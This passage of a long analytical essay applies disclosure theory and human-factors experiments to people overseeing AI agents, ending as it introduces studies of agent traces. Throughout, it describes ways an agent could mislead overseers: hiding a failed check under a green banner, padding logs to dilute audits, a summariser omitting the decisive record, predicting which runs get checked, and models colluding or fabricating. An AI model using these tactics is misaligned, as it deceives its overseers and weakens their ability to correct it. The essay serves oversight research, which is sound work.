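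Access to raw data can fail to restore control when two sources, A and B, each with its own subject, compete for readers who can follow only one. Each disclosure has a salience s between 0 and 1, which is its power to draw attention. If both sources disclose, a reader looks at A with probability (1 + s_A − s_B)/2. With saliences of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, nine readers in ten look at A. By the same logic, an agent that had to log a failed check could leave the entry in plain text and draw attention away from it with a green banner above the checks that passed.

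Salient disclosures also draw attention away from silence, and Hirshleifer and colleagues show that forcing both sources to disclose more can therefore make beliefs less accurate. Their main numerical example sets salience at 0.99 for both sources. By their formulas, each source withholds the worst 41% of its news when there is no disclosure rule, and the mean squared error of average beliefs is about 0.032. A rule that cuts the withheld share to 20% raises the error to about 0.035, because disclosures become so common that hardly anyone notices when a source is still withholding its worst news.

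However, a rule that requires full disclosure lowers the error to about 0.021, so the example is a much stronger argument against partial disclosure than against full disclosure. Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that no regulator can require disclosure about everything, which limits this remedy. If a company demands complete logs from one agent, its engineers may pay less attention to gaps in another agent's logs.

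### Readers who can check only one thing

The same theory also gives readers some defences. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a listener who can verify only one of two facts. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the listener should accept if the two values add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both values and always wants the listener to accept. The listener cannot punish a lie.

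A listener who ignores the speaker does best to check one fact and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A better rule is to let the speaker make a claim, check a fact that the speaker puts at 2/3 or more, and accept only if the check confirms it. This reduces errors to a sixth of cases, those where the two facts reach the required total but neither reaches 2/3, and those where one fact reaches 2/3 but the other is too low to make up the total. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better here. They also show that in any problem with two facts, whatever the probabilities, a listener using the best rule errs at most a third of the time.

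Sometimes the listener has to choose at random which fact to check. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. That witness's testimony alone doesn't reveal whether the lawyer is right. The judge does best to ask the lawyer what both witnesses said, then toss a coin to choose which one to investigate, and reject the claim if that witness's testimony differs from the lawyer's account. A lawyer who knew which witness the judge would pick could describe that testimony truthfully and invent the other.

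Overseers may benefit from setting a demanding standard rather than from choosing what to verify. In a later paper, Glazer and Rubinstein let the speaker decide which fact to reveal, and the listener could do as well as when the listener chose. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested both arrangements in the laboratory. When senders chose, they usually revealed their stronger fact and exaggerated the weaker one. When receivers chose, they checked erratically and often missed the stronger fact. Receivers earned about the same in both cases, and less than they would have under the best rule.

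An engineer could therefore let the agent choose its evidence, as long as the engineer sets the standard the evidence must meet and the agent can't forge it. The comparison is loose, because a log contains thousands of facts and the agent may have written most of them.

### Unannounced checks

Even rare checks can discourage misreporting if the source doesn't know when they will come and has something to lose. Suppose a misreport gains the source 1, whether or not it is caught, and has a 2% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is 2% of the full penalty, so misreporting loses on average if the full penalty is above 50. This reasoning goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pair of AI models in which one answers and the other audits.

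The 2% has to be the chance of catching the misreport, and dilution lowers that chance. If someone examines 2% of runs but opens only 50 of the 1,000 documents in each, the chance of finding the decisive one is 0.1%, and the penalty has to exceed 1,000. With 10,000 documents in each run, the penalty has to exceed 10,000, so a source that can make its record ten times longer can weaken any penalty tenfold.

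Auditors may also lose the incentive to check. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, they weigh the reward for catching a bad answer against the effort of looking. Suppose a catch is worth 10 units, a check takes 1 unit of effort, and false alarms carry no penalty. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than one answer in ten is bad, and in the only equilibrium exactly one in ten is bad. Doubling the penalty for being caught from 50 to 100 halves the rate of checking, from 2% to 1%, and leaves the number of bad answers unchanged. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the rate of checks in advance and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an auditor who commits in this way on a limited budget, and they plan for the agents settling on the equilibrium that hurts the auditor most.

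Agarwal and colleagues define a penalty for an AI system as a training signal that makes a behaviour less likely. On that definition, a penalty of 50 is real only if the result of the check is used in training, so penalising an agent whose weights will never change again has no effect on it. Rare penalties also teach unreliably. If training includes 100 misreports and each has a 2% chance of being caught, there is a 13% chance that none is penalised. A fine on the company that runs the agent is a penalty in the ordinary sense, and it may work better because the company can retrain or replace the agent.

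Agarwal and colleagues trained one small language model to write code or decline, and another to write tests that would expose bugs in the code. When they adjusted the rewards as the two models learned, the share of tasks answered with wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. On a separate set of problems, the model trained with adaptive rewards gave far fewer wrong answers than one trained with fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems because it declined so often. The researchers did only one training run per method and checked every answer against known tests. The experiment shows that penalties can change a model's behavior when the trainer always knows whether an answer is correct, which is very different from a 2% chance that a human checks it.

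*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) studies AI agents that face random audits. Under strict punishment, the agents failed 17% of audits and complied more than they did under weaker punishment. A few random spot checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did.

Checking a report also requires other evidence to compare it with. *Truth and Deception* (2026) shows that an enforcer who sees a sender's reports but never learns the true state of the world cannot distinguish deliberate bias from loose wording. An engineer who had only the agent's notes would be in that position. The database's replies make a penalty possible because the agent didn't write them.

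A source can adapt to checking without becoming honest. Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, points out that such a source can influence both whether the reader accepts and whether the reader checks. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), easier checking makes the source's best public message less informative, because bold claims attract scrutiny. Better access to the raw record could therefore make the accompanying summary vaguer. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models argue for job candidates, insurance claims and used cars before other models that could verify only some of what they read. The models making the case switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on how much could be checked.

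### Sources that compete

Another defence is to have more than one source. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) studies two sellers, each with a product that is good with probability μ, and a buyer who must pick one. The effort of paying attention takes the same squared-distance form as in the dial example, scaled by k. Full disclosure by both sellers is an equilibrium if k is above 1/2 and μ lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). When k is 1, this holds for any μ from 25% to 75%.

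In this model, competing sellers can both disclose everything only if learning takes the buyer enough effort. If it takes little or none, at least one seller gains by withholding something. If it takes enough, the buyer wants to study only one product, and it doesn't matter which, so a seller who hides something loses the buyer's attention to the rival and gains nothing. A single seller never discloses everything in this model, because the buyer has nowhere else to look. But *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) finds that a lone sender may reveal more when reading takes a little effort than when it takes none, since the message has to be worth reading.

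Even when both sellers disclose everything, the buyer may not become well informed. With k at 1 and μ at 50%, the buyer studies one product just enough to move the estimated chance that it is good to 25% or 75%, and ends up with a good product 62.5% of the time. Picking at random would give 50%, and complete knowledge of both products would give 75%. For every k and μ, the model also has an equilibrium in which neither seller discloses anything and the buyer doesn't look.

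Competition between senders helps the reader less reliably in other models. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), an extra sender always helps the reader if hiding information takes effort, but if disclosing it takes effort, each sender discloses less when another is present, and the reader may gain nothing. Persson finds that when many experts promote different proposals, and proposing takes little effort, poor proposals increase until the reader stops screening them and picks at random. A manager with forty agents all requesting approval faces this kind of competition.

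An overseer would want competition between sources that have opposite aims and evidence on the same question. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) ask how a platform should divide space between two such advocates, who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The reader simply averages whatever appears. In their example, a fifth of all findings have the value 9 and the rest 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high answer and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If the platform displays equal numbers of each, the reader estimates 6.5.

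The platform can correct this by giving every finding its own fixed space in advance and leaving that space empty if the advocate withholds the finding. The advocate for a high answer then has few 9s to show and can't give them the space reserved for other findings. With many findings, the display shows one 9 for every four 4s, and the reader arrives at 5. A summary that gives one reason to approve and one reason to refuse produces 6.5, though many people would call it balanced. The correction makes the answer less precise than it would be with every finding on display, and it relies on someone fixing the list of findings before the advocates see the results.

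### Whoever ranks the record

A reader who can open only 50 of 10,000 documents will want help choosing them, which gives the helper great power over what the reader sees. A random choice would include the decisive document 0.5% of the time. A capable AI could raise that to nearly 100%, or lower it to zero by ranking the document fifty-first. An AI that summarises the documents can hide the decisive one by leaving it out, whereas the original source needed thousands of extra pages to hide it.

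The layer has less influence than the source only under certain assumptions, the most basic being that the two have separate aims. If both were trained with rewards for completing tasks, they are in effect a single source, and Agarwal and colleagues note that an answering model and its auditor may collude. A layer with separate aims may still not serve the overseer. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) models a platform that profits from users' attention and has no stake in what they decide. If it earns its money from material irrelevant to the decision, its best policy is to mix noise with just enough useful information to keep people reading, so that the information is worth no more to them than the time it takes. An assistant rewarded for being used could learn to do the same. A layer that shares the overseer's aims avoids both problems, though it still has those of an honest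 but imperfect filter.

Doing the work and checking it may also require different skills. In tournaments run by Mahmud and colleagues, models that were good at persuading were often worse at seeing through persuasion, so the model that does the work best isn't necessarily the right one to check it.

The layer must also be unable to predict what the overseer will check. If it can predict which 2% of runs a person will open, omissions in the other 98% will never be caught, so no penalty can deter them. The layer therefore can't be allowed to pick the sample, schedule the review or supply all the links that the overseer follows. If someone opens 40 documents from the layer's ranking and 10 drawn at random from the whole record, there is only a 0.1% chance that the random 10 include the decisive one. The random draw is therefore useful mainly for learning, over many runs, what the layer tends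 to omit.

Finally, the layer must work from a record that it can't alter. It then can't hide a document among new ones, and anything it omits stays in the record for someone else to find. This protects the record from the layer but not from the agent that produced it. If the payroll agent had spread its changes over 312 tidy exceptions, an honest layer would face the same problem and might well report 312 minor exceptions.

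Even when all of these assumptions hold, the layer determines what the overseer reads first, and a busy overseer may read nothing else. A company can measure this effect by running the earlier test of control with two independently built layers.

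## Experiments on whether more information improves decisions

The models assume that readers ration their attention sensibly. Since the 1970s, experimenters have tested what people actually do when given more to read. They usually give several groups the same kind of decision with different amounts of information, and look for information overload, in which people make worse decisions because they have more information than they can process. None of the participants described below had a computer's recommendation to follow or check. Much of the disagreement between these studies is about what counts as a good decision.

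### Scoring a choice of detergent

The argument began with an experiment that the consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby and two colleagues published in 1974. In it, 153 students chose among 4, 8 or 12 brands of laundry detergent and saw 2, 4 or 6 facts about each. The students also described their ideal detergent, and a choice counted as correct if it was the brand closest to that ideal. Students with the most information chose correctly less often, although they felt more satisfied and less confused. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby and colleagues (1974) repeated the test with 192 housewives and concluded that the results "tend to confirm" a limit on how much information shoppers can use.

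J. Edward Russo disputed the first result in a reply titled *More Information Is Better*. Someone who picks at random finds the best of 4 brands a quarter of the time, but the best of 12 only a twelfth of the time. If shoppers choose correctly 50% of the time with 4 brands and 30% of the time with 12, their accuracy falls, but they go from twice as good as guessing to 3.6 times as good. Jacoby had also measured information load as the number of brands multiplied by the number of facts per brand. When Russo separated the two, more facts per brand were associated with better choices.

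In 1982, Naresh Malhotra and two colleagues reanalysed Jacoby's data with a statistical model suited to right-or-wrong outcomes and found little sign of overload. But Malhotra did find overload in an experiment of his own, in which people chose between houses, once they had 10 or more houses to compare or 15 or more facts about each. In 1987, Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin revived the broader claim by separating the quality of information from its quantity. A published comment on their work, *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, welcomed that distinction but argued that their data did not clearly demonstrate overload.

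Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. In one later experiment, decisions first improved and then got worse as information increased, but only when people had to hurry.

Jacoby himself wrote in 1984 that shoppers can be overloaded with information but seldom are, because they stop reading well before that point. The payroll engineer is also more likely to stop before reaching the damaged records than to be overwhelmed.

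### More data and more confidence

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp had 32 judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists and the rest students, read a young man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how sure they were of their answers. They would have got 20% right by guessing. They got 26% right after the first part and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

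Paul Slovic ran a similar test with eight people who predicted horse races for a living. They chose the facts they considered most useful and saw 5, then 10, 20 and 40 of them for each of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed. According to Collins's *Additional information*, the handicappers picked an average of 17% of winners with either 5 or 40 facts, but the share they expected to pick rose from 19% to more than 30%. Individually, three became less accurate with more data, two became more accurate and three stayed the same. The design made a flat average likely, because the handicappers saw the facts they valued most first, so they expected the last 20 to add least.

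*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three further studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them, in which people who knew college football well predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues think this happens because people don't allow for their limited ability to use additional information.

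This pattern depends partly on how the experimenter asks about confidence. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated quantities and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Their ranges were too narrow, as usual, but more information made the ranges wider and the estimates more accurate, so overconfidence fell. An overseer might therefore be less overconfident when asked "how many records could be damaged?" than when asked "how sure are you that this is safe?", though nobody in these studies asked both questions about the same log.

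In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 business students to forecast three share prices three months ahead. For one share, the students saw only a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw figures from the company's accounts, and for a third they saw the accounts plus details such as the number of employees and the location of the headquarters. The students' average rating of how completely they had the relevant information, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.04 to 5.19 to 5.71, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The effect hardly varied with sex, financial knowledge or general overconfidence.

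However, the students did not become more confident of winning the small prizes offered for the best forecasts. As the information increased, their average estimate of their chance of winning nothing rose slightly, from 73% to 76%. Oehler and colleagues suggest that some students felt overwhelmed, or assumed that others would make better use of the figures. An engineer who scrolls through a long log might likewise feel well informed without feeling confident.

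The tasks in these studies also differ from oversight because they involved predicting outcomes that the data did not contain, such as the winner of a race or next quarter's share price, so additional facts had little chance of helping. The payroll log does contain the answer, and an engineer who reads and understands the right entries will be both more confident and correct. The results are a better guide to an engineer who reads much of the log without reaching those entries. That engineer has learned almost nothing about the damage but may feel much better informed than someone who read only the 150-word report.

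Extra information can also cost people money by making them overconfident. In one laboratory market, inexperienced investors who received extra accounting signals that added no predictive value became more confident, traded more aggressively, and had lower expected wealth.

### Facts that should make no difference

Irrelevant information can lead people to give less weight to relevant facts, which Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley named the dilution effect in 1981. In a typical experiment, participants who learn that a student studies 31 hours a week predict a high grade average. Participants who also learn some trivia about the student predict an average closer to the middle.

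A careful reasoner would multiply the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. Suppose an engineer starts at even odds that a migration has gone wrong, then reads a log entry that is nine times as likely to appear when a migration has gone wrong as when it has gone right. The odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Entries that are equally likely in either case leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

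People often seem to average the evidence instead. If the engineer takes the geometric average of the strength of the telling entry and two irrelevant ones, the odds are only about 2.1 to 1, a probability of about 68%. With nine irrelevant entries, the probability drops to about 55%. Real readers probably fall between full averaging and correct reasoning. Someone who reads the telling entry among hundreds of routine ones may still give it too little weight, and search tools don't solve this if they also return the routine entries.

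Making people answer for their judgments doesn't necessarily help. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that participants who expected to justify their predictions let irrelevant facts dilute them more, because they tried harder to use everything they had been given. Dilution may arise partly because people don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so participants may reasonably assume that the experimenter included each fact for a reason. In later work, warning people that some facts might be irrelevant reduced dilution in some conditions. If the conversational explanation is right, the effect should be weaker for a raw log, which nobody selected for the reader, than for a report that appears carefully written.

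Irrelevant details can also lead people to rely less on useful information. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes experiments in which basketball fans predicted games from statistics such as the half-time score. Fans who also knew the teams' names relied less on the statistics and favoured familiar teams, so their predictions were less accurate, though they were more confident in them. When fans placed real bets, those who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

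Economists often assume that people can ignore useless information without effort. Ian Chadd's research checked this assumption in 222 individual tests of more than 40 questions each, according to Newswise's *Irrelevant information interferes with making decisions new research reveals*. Irrelevant information often led people to worse choices, as did listing unavailable options, and the two together did more harm than either alone. Computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg studied diagrams that show how different factors cause an outcome. According to Lab Manager, most people in that research made worse decisions when given more facts and details.

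### True reports that are hard to read

In those experiments the researchers added the clutter, but *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) let a participant with something to gain add it. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of the models of sellers who bury bad news.

One player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 10. The other, the receiver, has to guess it and earns more for a closer guess. The sender earns more when the guess is higher. The sender must report the number truthfully but can write it as a string of numbers that add up to it. A sender whose number is 2 can write "2", "8, −3, 6, −9", or something much longer. Any receiver who does the sum correctly learns the number.

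Senders used complex reports more than half the time and benefited from doing so. Receivers made systematic mistakes with these reports. They could have limited those mistakes by treating complexity as a bad sign, since a sender with a 10 has good reason to simply write "10". Jin and colleagues offer two explanations that fit their data. Receivers may not realise that senders use complexity on purpose, or they may overestimate how well they can do the sums.

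The two explanations call for different remedies. Receivers who don't suspect the sender need a warning, while those who overrate their own arithmetic need feedback on their mistakes or a calculator. A calculator would remove the problem in the experiment because anyone can verify its answer, but not everyone can verify an AI's summary of a log.

It is also harder for an overseer to treat complexity as a bad sign. The receivers knew a simple report was always possible, but the payroll engineer doesn't know how short an honest log of the same job would have been. A clean migration might also produce 20,000 words. The engineer could compare logs of similar jobs and look harder at the unusually long ones, but that wouldn't help if every agent wrote at length.

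This experiment is stronger evidence about control than most of the others because the researchers knew the truth and the sender could change only how it was presented. Receivers failed the earlier test of control even though they had all the true information. The task required only addition, so a lack of expertise can't explain the result.

### Too many options

The best-known research on overload concerns the number of options rather than the amount of information about each one. In a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers at a grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who saw the small display bought a jam afterwards, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one.

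Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, appear to conflict on whether having more options generally does harm. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive numbers mean that more options did harm. A repeat of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket also found essentially no effect.

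Results varied widely around the average. Overload was about a quarter of a standard deviation greater in published studies than in unpublished ones, and it was smaller in newer studies than in older ones. With more options, people who knew the products or already had clear preferences did better than others by about half a standard deviation.

In *Choice overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) pooled 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They found that a larger selection does more harm when the task is difficult, the options are complex, people are unsure what they want, or people mainly want to save effort. Once Chernev and colleagues accounted for these four conditions, the overall effect of selection size was significant.

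The two teams had already argued about this in 2010, when Chernev's team objected that a single average mixes experiments designed to produce overload with others designed to prevent it. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd replied in 2011 that they had first left out some of those conditions and added them at the request of reviewers, one of whom was among the critics. When they removed every condition with time pressure, expertise or prior preferences, the average rose only to 0.04. Removing their own studies as well raised it to 0.14, with an interval that still included zero. They also pointed out that people had no strong preferences in 58 of the original 63 conditions, so a lack of preferences can't be enough to cause overload.

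Both teams can be right because they answer different questions. An average over all experiments describes the mix that researchers happened to run, while an average adjusted for the four conditions depends on the levels chosen for them. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, find that the effect varies substantially with the conditions and with which of six outcomes researchers measured.

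Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak varies by setting. Most experiments compare only two numbers of options, such as 6 and 24. Such an experiment will probably show overload if the peak is at 8, but that more is better if the peak is at 20. Zhang and Xu conclude from the pattern of conflicting results that overload is real. If they are right, no single amount of information is best for every overseer.

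This well-known research is an imperfect guide to oversight because it mostly measures whether people choose at all and how satisfied they are, not whether they choose correctly. It treats a shopper who leaves without choosing from 24 jams as a sign of overload. In oversight, not deciding can be the safer outcome, as when an engineer keeps data safe by delaying approval of a deletion because the log is confusing.

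Some experiments in Scheibehenne and colleagues' review come closer to testing whether more information improves decisions, because they varied the amount of information about each option. When people chose among pencils described by one feature, a selection of 30 did slightly better than a selection of 6, with an effect of −0.12 (positive values mean the larger selection did worse). When each pencil had six features, the larger selection did much worse, with an effect of 0.81. Results for MP3 players were similar, at −0.28 with four features and 0.54 with nine. In a chocolate experiment, the effect was 0.08 without time pressure and 1.21 with it, but each of those figures comes from only 21 people.

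### Laws that require disclosure

Governments have run a much larger test by requiring lenders, doctors, websites and many others to disclose information to the public. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that this mostly fails. They say people don't read disclosures, don't understand the ones they read, and receive too many for even a diligent person to keep up with. In their view, simpler forms wouldn't solve this because the underlying choices are complicated. They think people usually want advice rather than data.

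Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did left too quickly to have read much of it. The shoppers ignored the agreement even though they were spending their own money. In the laboratory experiments, nearly everyone at least looks at the material, so those experiments may overstate how much information helps.

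Critics reply that Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge a whole policy by its worst examples. In a field experiment with payday borrowers, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse gave some of them a short comparison of the loan's cost in dollars as fees added up. Those borrowers took out about 11% fewer payday loans over the following months. Richard Craswell, another law professor, argues that disclosure can work even if few customers read it, because sellers may improve their products to attract those who do.

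The most famous evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County, and it has since been challenged. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after the county made restaurants display a letter grade. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall largely to a salmonella outbreak in the region before the grades began.

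The more promising disclosures in this debate are short, and someone other than the seller decided what they should contain. A letter grade, for example, is a summary controlled by the inspector. The critics' examples therefore support well-designed, independent summaries more than they support giving people the raw data.

Craswell's argument also applies better to oversight when many people rely on the same document or system. Thousands of customers sign the same software licence, so one careful reader can warn the others. Published records of a widely used AI system could work the same way, with journalists or rival companies reading them. But the payroll migration happens once, and if its engineer doesn't read the log before approving the deletion, no other reader can make up for it in time.

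### Short tasks and easy data

Most of the laboratory participants made small decisions for little or no money. Oehler and colleagues paid their students €5, plus a prize of at most €20 for each share. Someone whose job depends on a decision may well read more, although Tetlock and Boettger's result suggests that people who try harder can also give irrelevant facts more weight. Professional overseers also have time to learn which entries to skip, unlike participants in a single session. But they can also get bored reading hundreds of clean logs in a row, which a single session can't reproduce.

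The experimenters also did most of the searching for participants, giving them facts about detergents or houses to combine. An engineer reading a log has to find the relevant entries first, and the difficulty of that search may matter more than the number of facts that bear on the decision.

The data were also easy to understand, such as the price of a pencil or a string of small numbers to add up, so these studies mainly test limited attention. They provide much less evidence about people who are short of both attention and expertise. Oskamp's clinicians and Slovic's handicappers were experts, but they were trying to predict outcomes that are difficult even for experts to foresee. Neither study tested readers who had the answer in front of them but lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

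Few of the experiments varied the facts and their presentation separately, as a test of control requires. A closer test would vary them separately, using real logs, and pay engineers for refusing harmful deletions and approving the rest. Harmful deletions would also have to be rare, because people who find a defect in every second log will keep looking for more.

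## Experiments in which people can check the evidence behind an automated answer

Overseers of AI systems, unlike the participants in those experiments, usually have a machine's answer to accept or reject, and they often see it before any of the evidence. Psychologists have studied this situation since the 1990s, first with equipment for cockpits and control rooms and more recently with AI agents. They mostly count commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong automated recommendation although evidence against it was available. In nearly all the experiments below, participants could reach that evidence in a few clicks.

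### A diagnosis that a few readings could test

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. When a red alarm comes on, the operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the matching repair. The operator has to click to see each tank level, flow rate or history graph, which then stays visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

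An automated aid names the fault, and operators can usually confirm or refute its diagnosis by opening two to four readings, though the hardest faults also require two trial interventions in the system. Checking is rarely easier than this, because the raw record is a handful of numbers that the aid didn't produce and that the operators had learned to interpret.

The first experiment had 56 students in four equal groups. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed recommended actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. All the students had passed a test on identifying and managing the faults. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before acting on it. The aid's first 18 diagnoses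 were right, and its nineteenth was wrong.

When the aid displayed a confident wrong answer, 18 of the 42 operators using it (43%) followed that answer. Of the 14 operators without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Adding the wrong answer to the screen thus cut the share of correct decisions from 93% to 57%. This comparison comes close to the test of control set out earlier, because all the operators faced the same fault and could open the same readings.

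Operators still made better decisions on average with the aid. When it was right, they made the correct diagnosis almost every time, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Even with the nineteenth fault included, the aided operators were right about 98% of the time. On these figures, if operators kept catching the same share of its errors, the aid would have to misdiagnose about one fault in five before people did better alone. An employer would have good reason to keep such an aid, and might never notice that its operators caught little more than half of its mistakes.

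Commission error rates vary widely, even for one task in one laboratory. Manzey and colleagues report rates of 21% and 75% in two earlier studies that used much the same simulation. The higher rate comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey with only 24 participants.

### Looking without taking it in

The simulation recorded every click, so Manzey and colleagues could see which readings each operator opened. Of the 18 operators who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to refute it, so trusting the machine and not looking at the readings can't explain most of these errors. Aided operators opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and that share didn't fall as the aid went on being right. They did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save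 effort.

The operators who caught the error differed from those who missed it mainly in how long they looked at the readings. When the readings contradicted the aid, the operators who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before. Those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right.

A second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, looked into what people had taken in. The simulation stopped as soon as an operator accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the operator had opened and what they showed. Eleven people had accepted it, and their errors had three different causes:

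- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. In fact it was much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

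Only one of these 11 errors is explained by a person seeing contrary evidence and discounting it, which is often the main public worry about AI advice. The numbers are small, and a questionnaire tests memory rather than perception, so someone who noticed the low flow and decided to ignore it might afterwards have remembered it as normal. But the longer looks in the first experiment, which did not depend on memory, also suggest that many people opened the evidence without taking it in.

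This makes it harder to verify that oversight is taking place. A company can easily record which log entries its engineers open before they approve an agent's work, and use that record to identify people who never look. But 11 of the 18 operators who made the error in the first experiment, and five of the 11 in the second, would have passed this check.

Operators also checked differently when the aid did more of the work. In the first experiment, all three aids gave the same diagnosis and left the same readings available. Operators whose aid would also carry out the repair chose the correct repair in 21 seconds on average, against 28 seconds for the other two groups. With the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but tended to skip the trial interventions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. They did not make more commission errors than the others, although with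 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

### Pilots and recruiters

One proposed remedy is to have the machine describe the situation and leave the decision to the person. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing condition, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

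The status and command displays both helped pilots handle icing when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. According to Manzey and colleagues, this happened mainly because pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better than command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

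The life-support experiment doesn't support that advice, since an aid that gave only a diagnosis misled people about as often as one that also recommended actions. Time pressure may explain some of the difference, because a pilot in icing has to respond quickly and can't call up a history graph first. Both experiments had small groups, so the conflict could also be due to chance.

Another remedy is to show people less condensed data. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Half saw a single matching score for each applicant on the first screen. The others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Everyone could click through to the same details about each applicant. The researchers planted three mistakes for each job. The dashboard overrated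 two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the degree title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only on the detailed pages.

The results don't show that less aggregated data reduced automation bias or improved decisions, although the paper's abstract recommends it for both purposes. People with separate ratings spent longer on the first screen (181 seconds against 106 for the first job), presumably because it had more on it. They did not look further into the details, and they chose no better, with 4.28 correct applicants out of five against 4.17 for the first job, and 4.43 against 4.26 for the second. Separate ratings are still a summary, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of starting people off with the applications themselves.

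People who were warned that the system might make errors opened about 15 of the most detailed pages for the first job, compared with about eight in the control group. They thought more highly of their decisions, but they did not pick more of the right applicants. Another group, who were told that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards, checked no more than the control group.

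Across all the groups, people who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. This may mean that checking helps, or that careful people both check more and choose better. The task was also rather easy, with every group averaging more than four correct choices out of five, so no intervention could have improved the results much.

### Reading an agent's trace

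An AI agent produces far more evidence than a control panel. Many agents display a trace, a record of their steps that may include the plan, each action with the stated reason for it, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and runs code for its user.

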